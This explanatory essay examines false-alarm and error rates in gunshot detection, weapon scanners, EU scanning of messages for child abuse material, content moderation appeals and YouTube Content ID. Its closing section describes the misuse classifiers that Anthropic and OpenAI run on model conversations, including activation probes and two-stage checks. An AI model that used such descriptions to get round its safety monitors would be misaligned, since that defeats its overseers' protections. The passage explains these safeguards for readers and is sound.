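Chicago's alerts stopped on 23 September 2024, after Mayor Brandon Johnson decided not to renew the contract. Type Investigations (2024) reported that the system had also routinely failed to detect shootings in the areas it covered. In November 2026 voters overwhelmingly backed the return of gunshot detection in a non-binding referendum, according to CBS News' *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*. The ballot described technology that "informs first responders when gunshots are detected", which assumes that the alerts are correct. WTTW News' *New Survey Finds Support for Gunshot Detection System* (2026) reported a poll that month in which most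 respondents worried that false reports would waste police time. On 18 November the city council gave the chief procurement officer 30 days to award a replacement contract or explain the delay, according to Lum's *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement* (2026).

### A weapon scanner that found no guns

Officers can settle a weapon scanner's alert in seconds by searching the bag. The argument is then over what counts as a weapon worth finding. In summer 2024, New York police tested Evolv's walk-through scanners in subway stations. The scanners checked 2,749 people, raised 118 false alarms, and found 12 knives and no guns.

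| What counts as a correct alert | False alarms | Per-scan error rate | Per-alert error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knife or a gun | 118 | 4.3% | 91% |
| Only a gun | 130 | 4.7% | 100% |

Counting the 12 knives as false alarms hardly changes the per-scan rate, but it lowers the share of correct alerts from one in 11 to zero. Both ways of counting are reasonable. People get stabbed on trains, so finding a knife can be useful, but some of the 12 may have been pocket tools that their owners could lawfully carry, and those would be false alarms.

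The scanners may have found no guns because nobody who walked through had one, and anyone carrying a gun had good reason to use another entrance. If one rider in 10,000 carried a gun and the scanners caught every one, they would still raise about 470 other alerts for each gun.

The per-scan rate is also high. The scanners wrongly flagged about one rider in 23, while the Metropolitan Police's cameras wrongly flagged about one face in 315,000 in the year to September 2025. At the pilot's rate, scanning a million riders a day would lead to about 43,000 needless searches daily.

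## Scanning private messages for child abuse material

Checking an alert about a private message is more intrusive than searching a bag, because somebody has to look at a stranger's pictures or read a stranger's conversation. In Europe, staff at a technology company, an American clearing house and a police force may do this one after another, and they do not all ask the same question. Error rates for message scanning based on their answers range from far below 1% to almost 50%.

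EU privacy law generally forbids email and messaging companies from searching what their users send. Since 2021, with a gap in 2026, a temporary exception, Regulation 2021/1232, has let them search for child sexual abuse. Companies that use it must report on their scanning every year. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, did so for 2023 and 2024. Both supporters and opponents of scanning quote their figures, which appear in the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025).

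### Known images, new images and grooming

Software finds known abuse images by matching hashes, which are short strings of numbers computed from the images. Once an analyst confirms that an image shows abuse, its hash goes on a shared list. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such material, has given companies over nine million hashes, according to *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* (Wilde, 2026). A company's scanner computes the hash of each file that users send and looks for it on the list.

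A cryptographic hash, such as MD5, finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, stays nearly the same when someone crops an image, resizes it or adds a filter, so it also finds altered copies. With a perceptual hash, somebody must decide how similar two hashes have to be to count as a match.

Hashes cannot find an image that no analyst has seen, so companies use classifiers to score new images. These are programs that learn from labelled examples. Software for detecting grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust in order to abuse them, rates the text of a conversation on a series of characteristics and combines the ratings into a probability. Conversations above the company's threshold go to a human moderator, so each alert covers a conversation rather than a file.

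The Commission confuses two measures of classifier accuracy. Thorn, an American non-profit, offers a classifier that users can set to 99% precision, which the Commission describes as "a 0.1% false positive rate". Precision is calculated over the files the classifier flags, and the false positive rate over the files that show no abuse. Both figures can be true only if at least one scanned file in 11 shows abuse.

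Abuse files are much rarer in people's email than they might be in a test set. In 2023 Microsoft identified about 32,000 abuse files among 11.7 billion items worldwide, or one in 366,000. A classifier with a 0.1% false positive rate would have raised 11.7 million false alarms on the same traffic, and even if it had found all 32,000 real files, 99.7% of its alerts would have been wrong. To reach 99% precision, it could have flagged only one innocent item in 36 million. Microsoft's scanners surely missed some new material, but even if the true share of abuse files were ten times higher, 97% of the alerts would still have been wrong.

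The Commission also mixes denominators in its figures for grooming. It cites an "accuracy rate" of 87% at Yubo and an accuracy of 92% in a review of published research. Yubo's figure is a precision, because moderators confirmed 87 of every 100 conversations that the software flagged. The research figure is the share of all conversations, flagged or not, that were classified correctly, so comparing the two doesn't show which software is better.

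### From the company to the police

Companies have reviewers check files that match a hash, though not necessarily every file. Google told the Commission that in 2023 its staff looked at all suspected new images before reporting them. All five companies send their reports to NCMEC. According to the situation report for 2023 by the BKA, Germany's federal criminal police, NCMEC checks the reports and forwards them to the central police office of the country where the offence presumably took place, which in Germany is the BKA. BKA staff decide whether a report describes a crime under German law, look for clues that could identify a suspect, and pass the usable reports to the local police, who bring in prosecutors.

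Companies count files, NCMEC counts reports, and police count cases. The 950,817 reports NCMEC received about the EU in 2024 contained 2.65 million files. Swedish authorities told the Commission that several reports about one user can end as a single case. Danish police received 10,918 reports in 2024 and opened 2,097 cases. Counts of reports can also differ, as NCMEC lists 79,174 reports concerning Poland in 2024, while Poland recorded 9,293 from all sources.

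### One column, several formulas

The Commission's table has one column of error ratios for each year, but the companies calculated these ratios differently. No company used the EU's standard reporting form.

| Company | Errors counted | Divided by | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Flagged items that reviewers rejected | All flagged items | 1.14% (18 of 1,576) | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) |
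| Yubo | Flagged cases in which moderators took no action | All flagged cases | 20% | 13% |
| Meta | Items restored and account actions reversed | All items acted on | 0.32% (11,600 of 3.6 million) | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) |
| LinkedIn | Account actions reversed | Appeals | 0% (0 of 0) | 0% (0 of 0) |
| Microsoft | None given | None given | None | None |

Google and Yubo published error rates per alert, counting an alert as correct if a human reviewer confirmed it. Their results differ so much mainly because Google's figures cover only hash matching, while Yubo's cover grooming and new images. Yubo did not publish the counts behind its percentages. If the 4,484 cases it identified in 2024 were the flags its moderators upheld, there were about 5,150 flags, of which about 670 were false alarms. That is a guess, because some of the cases may have begun with a user's complaint.

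Meta's figure also divides by alerts, but it counts a mistake only if a user appeals and Meta agrees. Every unchallenged alert therefore counts as correct, as in ShotSpotter's published rate. In 2023, users appealed about 254,500 of the 3.6 million items, and Meta reversed its decision on 11,600. That is 4.6% of the appealed items, or 14 times the published rate. In 2024, Meta reversed its decision on 1,800 of 76,900 appealed items, or 2.3%.

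If Meta was wrong about unappealed items as often as appealed ones, it made about 164,000 mistakes in 2023. The real number is probably lower, since people who know they sent abuse images have less reason to appeal. But some innocent people surely give up without appealing, and Meta judges the appeals itself. Meta, which supplied nearly all the data, most likely had an error rate between 0.32% and 4.6% in 2023.

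Meta's improvement is also smaller than it looks. The published rate fell by almost two-thirds from 2023 to 2024, partly because the share of items that users appealed fell from 7% to 5%. That drop alone would have cut the rate by more than a quarter, even if the software had made just as many mistakes in both years.

LinkedIn's 0% comes from dividing zero by zero, which is undefined. The company found two abuse images in 2023 and one in 2024, after scanning more than 24 million files each year. For 2024, even the zero in the denominator seems to be wrong, because another table in the same document records one complaint from a LinkedIn user.

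To see how much the formulas' results can differ, suppose a company scans a billion files and flags 10,000, of which 1,000 are false alarms. Reviewers reject 800 of the false alarms, and the company acts on the other 9,200 flagged files, including 200 innocent ones. Then 400 users appeal and 50 win.

| Formula | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google's | 800 ÷ 10,000 | 8% |
| Meta's | 50 ÷ 9,200 | 0.5% |
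| LinkedIn's | 50 ÷ 400 | 12.5% |
| Per scan | 1,000 ÷ 1 billion | 0.0001% |

Of the software's alerts, 10% were wrong, and 2.2% of the company's actions affected innocent people. Neither number appears in the table.

Microsoft said it had too little data to calculate an error rate, although it had reversed decisions on 34 items. Based on the number of items it reported scanning, that is one known mistake per 344 million scans, even if all 34 reversals fell in 2023. If all 32,000 files Microsoft identified had been false alarms, the per-scan error rate would have been only 0.00027%.

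The Commission concludes that reviewers "overwhelmingly" confirm the material that software flags. Only Google and Yubo reported figures on reviewers' decisions, and Google's are based on 3,410 flagged items over two years. Meta acted on 5.1 million items in the same period but did not report how many flags its reviewers rejected.

Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against scanning, instead emphasizes the entries in the table least favorable to it. His *Chat control evaluation report* is right to stress Yubo's 13% and 20% and Microsoft's missing rate, but it leaves out Google's rate. Breyer also takes the Commission's remark that the statistics leave out human review to mean that the software performs even worse than the table suggests. However, Google's and Yubo's figures describe the software before review, so fewer innocent users than those figures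 suggest should be reported to the police.

### Half of the German reports

The figure that critics quote most often is the share of reports reaching the police that are not criminally relevant. According to the Bundesministerium des Innern's *Sexueller Missbrauch von Kindern* (2025), a joint press release with the BKA, the BKA received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024, and 106,353 of them were criminally relevant under German law. The remaining 99,375, or 48.3%, were not. For 2023, a Bundestag paper citing the BKA's situation report puts the relevant reports at 89,336. The BKA received 180,287 that year, so the irrelevant share was 50.4%.

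Breyer, in *‘Danger to Democracy’*, presents this as "an error rate of 48% in 2024". It is a real per-report rate, but it does not measure how often detectors are wrong. A company checks whether a file matches the list or looks like abuse, while the BKA checks whether the report describes an offence in Germany. A scanner can match a picture correctly and the report can still fail the BKA's test. Sweden likewise explained part of its own figures to the Commission by noting that not all reports reflect crimes under Swedish law.

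Many of the reports also had nothing to do with private messages. Only 36% of NCMEC's 2024 reports about the EU came from chat, messaging or email services, while 41% came from social media or gaming platforms. If the German reports had the same mixture, about 74,000 of them came from messaging services. The 99,375 irrelevant reports could include all of those 74,000 or none of them, so the German figure is consistent with any error rate for message scanning from 0% to 100%.

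It also leaves out some people whom the police wrongly suspected. In 2024, prosecutors in the state of North Rhine-Westphalia declined to open around 2,300 investigations because they concluded that the people concerned had done nothing wrong. Wilde, who got the number from Markus Hartmann, the head of the state's cybercrime unit, explains that someone had hijacked accounts and used them to post abuse material. The detectors were right about the files, so the reports would presumably count as criminally relevant even though the account holders were innocent.

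Critics still have good reasons to care about the 48%. By the time the BKA puts a report aside, at least one stranger outside the company has usually seen somebody's private pictures or messages, and the intrusion is the same whether the software made a mistake or German law differs from American law. Each report also takes up police time. The scanning is meant to catch offenders, so lawmakers need to know what share of the reports the police can use, much as the share of facial recognition alerts that led to an arrest mattered in London.

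Supporters can point to the other half of the reports, the more than 106,000 that concerned probable crimes and reached the German police in one year without any victim having to come forward. German police registered about 52,000 cases involving sexual images of children and teenagers in total, but not every report leads to a separate case. According to heise online's *Sexual abuse*, BKA president Holger Münch said that the office had ultimately passed cases to state authorities about 16,000 times, which is 8% of the reports it received. Calling the other 92% errors would be as misleading as calling the 48% errors, since several reports may concern one person and others may contain no clue to the suspect's identity.

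### One in 50 billion

At the other extreme, the Commission gives PhotoDNA's false positive rate as at most one in 50 billion, a figure it repeats in its conclusions. None of the five companies reported this number. The Commission's source is testimony that Hany Farid, a computer scientist who helped develop PhotoDNA, gave to a committee of the US House of Representatives in 2019. The Commission says the estimate is based on testing but does not describe the tests.

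People in the industry also quote a rate of one in a trillion. Wilde points out that nobody has published a method for this figure, and cites the researcher Martin Steinebach, who says it may be partly a test result and partly a mathematical derivation. Independent researchers cannot repeat the tests because they have no access to the real list, so they use substitute images.

Such claims mean little without a definition of a trial. A test that finds no errors shows, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about three divided by the number of trials. If a trial is an innocent image checked against the whole list, showing a rate below one in 50 billion would take about 150 billion images. If a trial is a comparison of one image with one hash, 400,000 images and 400,000 hashes are enough, because they make 160 billion pairs.

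As with a facial recognition watchlist, the error rate per file grows with the length of the list. With nine million hashes, one error in 50 billion comparisons becomes one false alarm in about 5,600 files. At that rate, Microsoft would have had 2.1 million false alarms in 2023. It identified only 32,000 files, so its software must be far more accurate than that, unless its reviewers threw out millions of matches.

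The claim of one in a trillion looks even weaker when the calculation runs the other way. If Microsoft compared 11.7 billion items with nine million hashes, it made about 100 quadrillion comparisons. Even if all 32,000 files it identified were innocent, the error rate would be only one in 3.3 trillion comparisons, and Microsoft could still truthfully have advertised a rate better than one in a trillion.

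If one in 50 billion is a rate per file, Microsoft should expect about one false match every four years. Google's results are hard to reconcile with a rate that low. Its reviewers rejected 18 hash matches in 2023. At one error in 50 billion files, that would imply that Google had scanned 900 billion files, or 2,000 for every person in the EU. Google may use other matching software or looser settings. Mistakes in the list of hashes are another likely cause. If an analyst adds a harmless picture to the list by mistake, the software will correctly match every copy of that picture, and each match will be a false alarm. A test on random innocent images cannot detect this, because those images do not include the picture on the list. Google, Microsoft and LinkedIn do have analysts recheck the hashes.

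The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026) reports an open letter in which 594 scientists call perceptual hashing "considerably less precise and secure than originally claimed" and warn that attackers could deliberately trigger false matches against innocent people. False-match rates from tests on ordinary pictures include only accidental matches, so they don't measure how easy such an attack would be.

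The same letter warns that an error rate of a few percentage points would expose the information of millions of people. For hash matching, this is much too pessimistic if the percentage is per scan. At 1%, Microsoft's scanners would have flagged 117 million innocent items in 2023. If the percentage is per alert, a few percent is close to the rate implied by Google and Meta's appeals, but the number of wrongly flagged items would be in the tens of thousands. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *EU academic letter response* made a similar point about an earlier letter, saying that critics had predicted a "false positive apocalypse" from PhotoDNA that never came. The published counts support the centre's argument for known images, but the argument does not apply to classifiers.

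### Material that nobody has catalogued

Wilde, a researcher at the Charité hospital in Berlin, argues that looking for new material raises a problem that better software cannot solve. A scanning law has to settle whose messages companies may search and what they look for. Searching everyone instead of suspects makes the base rate tiny and most alerts wrong, but better models, higher thresholds and more reviewers all help with this. When companies look for known images, testers know from the list which files should match. No such list exists for images that nobody has identified, so Wilde concludes that nobody can establish an error rate for them in advance.

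The argument draws on a result that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, after working with Alan Turing. From a sample of animals, a biologist can estimate roughly what share of the population belongs to species missing from the sample, but not what those species are. The estimate also assumes that the population stays the same, but offenders change their behaviour to avoid detection.

The EU's draft permanent rules require detection technology to be "sufficiently reliable", and use the same wording for known images, new images and grooming. A recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain a law, calls for regular checks of both error rates on representative samples of data. Wilde objects that nobody can assemble a representative sample of material that, by definition, nobody has identified.

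The best figures for such classifiers come from unusually easy conditions. Hartmann's unit tested research classifiers on material that police had already seized from suspects, and found false positive rates of 5% to 7%. The software flagged flowers and babies in nappies. On Microsoft's 11.7 billion items, the same rates would mean between 585 million and 819 million false alarms. No messaging company would use the unit's settings, though. The unit chose them to miss as little as possible in seized evidence, where a false alarm takes up a few seconds of an investigator's time.

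The closest reply is in the Commission's report from nine months earlier. It treats accuracy on new material as something that companies can adjust with a threshold and that will improve with use and feedback, and it notes that Yubo's moderators confirmed 87% of flags. This answers part of Wilde's case, because once scanning has begun, reviewers can check everything the software flags and count the mistakes without knowing the correct answers in advance. The per-alert error rate for new material is therefore measurable if the reviewers can judge the images correctly, which is not always easy when the question is whether someone is 17 or 19.

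Recall is harder to measure because it requires searching the messages the software did not flag. With one abuse file in 366,000, reviewers would have to look through a million private files to find about three. Testers could instead train a classifier on older images and see whether it finds those that police discovered later, but these may differ from the images that no one has found.

Timing also supports Wilde's case. Before a law made scanning compulsory, a company could measure false alarms only by running the software on the ordinary messages of people whom nobody suspects, which is the practice in dispute. In an earlier letter, almost 500 researchers said they had found no evidence that machine learning could identify new abuse images at the necessary scale, according to Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal*.

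Under Wilde's proposal, companies could keep searching for known images, but they would have to measure these searches on unfiltered traffic and publish the results at intervals. An order to look for new material would require a plan, registered before scanning starts, for how someone will determine which alerts are right and against what baseline. The plan would not need to contain results, but if nobody could write a convincing one, Wilde would treat that as a reason to refuse the order. Wilde models this requirement on the National Research Council's polygraph study, which found that the test's supporters had not solved the same problem.

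### The law in December 2026

Regulation 2021/1232 was due to expire on 3 April 2026, and the Commission had proposed extending it by two years. Parliament rejected the extension on 26 March by 311 votes to 228, according to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026). The regulation then lapsed, as CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* recounts, and companies had no legal basis for scanning until the summer. Digital Policy Alert's *Council adopted Regulation extending the ePrivacy derogation for child sexual abuse detection* (2026) reports that the Council adopted new interim rules on 24 July. These rules, Regulation 2026/1881, let companies scan messages that are not end-to-end encrypted until 3 April 2028, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat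 Control* (2026).

The permanent law, which opponents call "chat control", has been under discussion since 2022. The Commission originally wanted authorities to be able to order companies to scan messages, including encrypted ones. In November 2025 the Council, which represents the member states, dropped the chapter on compulsory detection and asked the Commission to assess within three years whether such a duty was necessary and feasible, and how reliable the technology was. Wilde replies that nobody can carry out this assessment for new material.

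Negotiators from the Council, Parliament and the Commission met for the sixth time in late September 2026 and again failed to agree on private chats (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*). Parliament wants companies to search only specific users, with a judge's permission. The Council and the Commission want to make voluntary scanning of everyone permanent. The negotiators have not settled whether this scanning may cover new images and grooming. In the dispute over the interim rules, Parliament had proposed allowing searches for these only in individual cases, after someone made a concrete report.

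By late November the Council was apparently considering ways around Parliament's negotiating team, according to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026). Negotiators had provisionally left encrypted messages out of the law, but a document leaked on 1 December showed that Ireland, which chairs the Council, had proposed deleting the explicit protection of encryption from the voluntary scanning rules. The German Bar Association fears that companies could then scan messages on people's phones before they are encrypted, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026). Member states' ambassadors met on 2 December, and the negotiators planned to finish on 8 December, though Reuter thought this far from certain.

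NCMEC's reports about the EU from chat, messaging and email services fell from about 832,000 in 2023 to 344,000 in 2024. NCMEC partly blames companies that encrypted their services and stopped scanning.

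## Removed posts and the rate at which appeals succeed

When a platform removes a public post, the author can usually appeal, which adds a third denominator to the dispute over error rates, the number of decisions that people appealed. Defenders of a platform can say that hardly anyone appeals, and critics can say that most appeals succeed, but neither number is the share of removals that were wrong.

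### From a post to a reversed removal

Suppose a platform scans 100 million posts and removes one million of them, including 100,000 that broke no rule. Authors appeal 10,000 removals, and the platform reverses 6,000 of them.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Removal rate | Removals ÷ posts scanned | 1% |
| Appeal rate | Appeals ÷ removals | 1% |
| Reversal rate | Reversals ÷ appeals | 60% |
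| Reversals per removal | Reversals ÷ removals | 0.6% |
| Error rate per removal | Wrong removals ÷ removals | 10% |
| Per-scan error rate | Wrong removals ÷ posts scanned | 0.1% |

Here, a removal counts as an alert, although a person may already have checked the post. The platform can calculate the first four rates from its own records. The last two require the number of wrong removals, which the platform can estimate only by checking removed posts whose authors never appealed.

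In this example, 6% of authors whose posts were wrongly removed appealed, compared with only 0.4% of authors who had broken a rule. People who know they posted something forbidden have little reason to appeal, so mistakes make up a much larger share of appealed removals than of all removals. Most wronged authors didn't appeal either, perhaps because the post was trivial or because they did not know how. The difference in who appeals pushes the reversal rate above the true error rate, while the small share of wronged authors who appeal pushes the appeal rate below it.

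Very different systems could produce the same 1% and 60%.

| Error rate per removal | Wrong removals | Share of wronged authors who appeal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 60% |
| 10% | 100,000 | 6% |
| 30% | 300,000 | 2% |

If the platform decides every appeal correctly, then

error rate per removal = appeal rate × reversal rate ÷ share of wronged authors who appeal

Nobody knows the last number, just as nobody knows the share of real shootings that officers can confirm. On their own, the appeals establish only a minimum of 0.6%.

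Even the reversal rate can be hard to calculate. According to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, Meta restores some posts after appeals and others after finding the problem on its own, so dividing all restored posts by all appeals would overstate how often appeals succeed.

### Copyright claims on YouTube

YouTube's Content ID system compares each uploaded video with recordings supplied by rights holders, such as record labels. When it finds a match, the rights holder can block the video, track its views or take its advertising revenue. Rights holders take the revenue in over 90% of cases, so most mistaken claims cost the uploader income but leave the video online.

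YouTube's Content ID system made 2,502,941,368 copyright claims in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them, or 0.51%, and won 67.42% of the disputes. The rates were similar in the first half of 2021, the first period for which YouTube published such figures. EFF, an American digital rights group, noted in a critical response that uploaders had disputed fewer than 1% of claims and won 60% of the disputes.

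Multiplying the two rates for 2025 gives a successful dispute rate of about 0.35% of all claims, or 8.7 million disputes. If one in ten wronged uploaders disputed the claim, about 3.5% of claims were wrong, and if only one in 50 did, 17% were. Pixel Envy's *YouTube's Content ID Discourages Fair Use and Controls What We See Online* quotes an EFF paper arguing that creators depend on YouTube so heavily that they accept claims rather than put their accounts at risk. That would make the share who dispute small, but the argument doesn't include an estimate of that share.

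A successful dispute does not prove that the claim was wrong, either. A claim expires if the rights holder does not respond to the dispute within 30 days, and Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* counts expired claims as resolved in the uploader's favour, together with those that rights holders released voluntarily. A label may let a valid claim lapse because a video with 40 views is not worth an employee's time. Some valid disputes are also rejected at first. The rights holder rules on the first dispute against its own claim, and some of its rejections are evidently wrong, since uploaders who challenged a rejection won 75% of the time.

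YouTube also has a public web form for requesting removals, and uploaders contested 9.9% of those requests, about 20 times the rate for Content ID. The requests may be less reliable, and YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6% of them to be likely false claims of ownership. But an uploader also has more reason to contest losing a whole video than losing its advertising revenue.

An outside test doesn't depend on who complains. For *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert privately uploaded several thousand videos and compared Content ID's responses with the correct ones. Content ID flagged 45% of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have flagged. The paper blames the wrong claims on "copyright trolls" and YouTube's rules about who may use the system more than on the matching technology.

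The 45% is a false positive rate, so the share of wrong claims also depends on how many uploads contain protected work. If half of the uploads that resemble the test videos did, 45% of the claims on them would be wrong. If 95% did, about 4% would be. The researchers chose the test videos, so the false positive rate for ordinary uploads, many of which contain nothing anyone could claim, must be much lower.

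### Rulings by Appeals Centre Europe

Since 2024, people in the EU have been able to take a dispute with a platform to an independent body certified under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. The platform does not have to follow the body's ruling. Appeals Centre Europe, a certified body based in Dublin, published its first results in its *Transparency Report* (2025). It had overturned 77% of the 1,565 platform decisions it ruled on.

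MLex's *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds* (2025) reported that four large platforms had "more than three-quarters of their content-moderation decisions overturned". The sentence omits that these were only the decisions someone had taken to the centre.

The 77% also includes many cases that nobody at the centre had examined. If a platform does not send the disputed content within 30 days, the centre can make a "default decision" in the user's favour. Default decisions make up a much larger share in Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers a later period that overlaps with the first by five months.

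| | November 2024 to August 2025 | April 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rulings | 1,565 | 10,285 |
| Won by default | 52% | 72% |
| Overturned after review | 25% | 17% |
| Upheld after review | 23% | 12% |
| Overturned, as a share of all rulings | 77% | 88% |
| Overturned, as a share of reviewed cases | 52% | 59% |

The default decisions measure how well platforms cooperate with the centre, not how well they moderate. Most of these decisions concerned suspended accounts. The centre accepted more than 5,000 disputes about suspensions but received enough material to decide fewer than 150 on their merits, and it sided with the platform in about two-thirds of those. In its first report, when most rulings on suspensions were defaults, it had overturned more than 90% of the suspensions it ruled on.

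Even the 59% for reviewed cases combines two opposite mistakes. More than 2,100 of the 2,907 cases were about posts that a platform had left up after somebody reported them, and the centre overturned 63% of these decisions, which count as misses. Only 591 cases were about removed posts, and the centre overturned 306 of them, or 52%. In about 1,200 other disputes about removals, platforms failed to send the content. The platforms' error rate across all the disputed removals on which the centre ruled could therefore be anywhere from 17%, if they were right in all of these 1,200 or so disputes, to 84%, if they were wrong in all of them.

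The people who bring disputes also affect the result. Nearly half of the reviewed cases (1,433) were complaints about hate speech left online, and the centre overturned the platforms' decisions in 70% of them. Courthouse News' *Big Tech’s moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe’s appeals system* reports that advocacy groups, including digiQ in Slovakia and NEVER AGAIN in Poland, submitted large batches of these complaints. Such groups know the rules and have reason to choose clear violations. Euronews (2026) nevertheless took the 70% to mean that platforms were "systematically failing" to enforce their policies, but Thomas Hughes, the centre's chief executive, told Courthouse News that regulators should decide whether the problem was systemic.

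Some reversals are disagreements about what a rule means. Meta left up a French post claiming that people who do not identify as strictly male or female should see a psychiatrist. The centre recommended removing it, citing the stated reasons for Meta's policy and the company's general principles, but another reviewer could reasonably have agreed with Meta. A second dispute body, User Rights, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of its concluded cases, according to DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. The gap between 59% and 84.4% could come from different complaints, different reviewers or different treatment of missing evidence.

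### What platforms report to the EU

Far more appeals stay inside the platforms. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports the European Commission's count of 165 million contested decisions in two years, of which platforms reversed about 30%, or nearly 50 million. The eight largest social media platforms alone recorded 630 million moderation decisions in the second half of 2025, according to *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026). At that pace they would make about 2.5 billion in two years, so users contested at most about 7% of all decisions, and platforms reversed at most 2%.

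The same law requires platforms to publish error rates for their automated moderation, but these rates are not a safe basis for ranking the platforms. Trujillo and colleagues examined the first reports in the EU's new standard format and found problems with consistency and completeness on all eight platforms. Some platforms' reports conflicted with their entries in the EU's database of individual decisions. Earlier research had found that X, Facebook and Instagram reported making many decisions by software alone, but did not describe those decisions as fully automated in the database. An error rate for automated decisions means little if a company's two records conflict on which decisions were automated.

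The same error rate would also produce very different numbers of mistakes per user on different platforms. The Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* calculates that YouTube takes about 10,000 moderation actions on its own initiative per million EU users each month, and Pinterest about 355,000. If 5% of these actions were wrong on both platforms, YouTube would make 500 mistakes per million users each month and Pinterest 17,750. The user counts are doubtful, since YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents.

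### Meta's re-review of its removals

In January 2025, when Meta announced that it would remove fewer posts, it estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. Meta was removing millions of posts a day, and even at two million a day, that rate would mean 200,000 to 400,000 mistakes daily. Operators rarely publish an error rate per removal, especially one this high, but this estimate supported the change Meta wanted to make.

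According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company then halved its mistakes in the United States within a quarter by switching off some automated systems, raising the thresholds of others and sometimes requiring several reviews before a removal. *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%. These appear to be reductions in the number of mistakes, which falls when a company removes fewer posts, even if the same share of its removals are wrong. The Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science cites an estimate that Meta cut moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025. With an unchanged error rate, that cut alone would have reduced wrong removals there by 74%.

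Late in 2025, Meta began publishing its precision worldwide. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports in one paragraph that about one removal in ten was wrong and that wrong removals were less than 0.1% of everything people posted. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* gives the counts behind these rates, at least 36.5 million wrong removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in three months, or more than 570,000 a day together. At the end of the first half of 2026, precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

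The method, which Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes, is close to the random re-review that appeals cannot replace. Meta takes samples of the content it has acted on, and people label each item as a violation or not. Two people may label the same item, with a third to settle disagreements. The sample includes posts whose authors never appealed, so selection into appeals does not distort the result. It need not be large. If 9% of removals are wrong, a random sample of 10,000 will usually give an estimate within 0.6 percentage points of that. (Meta's worked example gets the definition backwards, describing 98% precision as 9,800 of 10,000 items "incorrectly identified as violating".)

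It is unclear how much of the apparent improvement since December 2024 is real. The earlier estimate left out large spam attacks, while the new measure covers "the majority" of Meta's enforcement actions, and Meta does not specify whether those attacks are included. Spam has a large effect on overall precision because Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of spam items each quarter and on fewer than ten million for violence and incitement, according to Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025). If 93% of 300 million spam removals were right but only 40% of ten million removals for violence, overall precision would still be 91%. Meta measures precision separately for different kinds of violation when it estimates the number of wrong removals, so it could publish those rates as well.

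Re-reviewing removed posts also cannot find violations that Meta missed, because Meta left those posts up. For misses, Meta publishes prevalence, the estimated share of content views that go to posts breaking its rules. The re-review also cannot detect mistakes that Meta's labellers share with its moderators, such as misunderstanding a dialect or reading a rule too broadly.

Appeals Centre Europe reviewed 508 disputed removals from Facebook and Instagram in its second report and overturned 265, or 52%, while Meta's own samples suggest that it is wrong in 8% or 9% of removals worldwide. The two results are compatible because the centre's cases came from people who thought they had been wronged, while Meta's samples weren't limited to such cases. The centre's reviewers may also be more willing to find a mistake than Meta's labellers. Meta could measure how much of the gap comes from this difference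 in judgment by sending the centre a random sample of removals, including those that nobody appealed.

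## Classifiers that look for misuse of AI models

Meta can estimate how many of its removals were wrong because people re-check a random sample of them. Checking is harder for questions to an AI model, since a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack may ask about the same virus in the same words. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both run classifiers that search conversations for signs of weapons work or hacking. Most of the rates discussed below measure how often these classifiers intervene, not how often they intervene by mistake.

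### What the classifiers read

Anthropic trains its classifier on artificial examples that it generates from what it calls a constitution, a set of plain-language rules about what the model may help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. The version Anthropic introduced in 2025 judged the user's prompt and the model's answer separately. Its replacement, described in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, judges them together, because an answer can look harmless on its own.

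The replacement works in two steps. A small program called a probe checks every exchange using the numbers the model computes internally as it writes, which takes almost no extra computation. A larger classifier then examines only the exchanges the probe flagged and decides whether to block them. The probe can raise many false alarms without users noticing, just as a passer-by never learns of a face match that an officer rejected on the screen.

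OpenAI's system is similar. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a fast classifier sorts conversations by topic, and a slower model checks conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity against a list of threats and blocks high-risk answers.

Users can set off a flag without typing anything suspicious. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the cybersecurity checks on Claude Opus 5 cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and connected tools. A document that somebody else wrote may therefore cause the flag.

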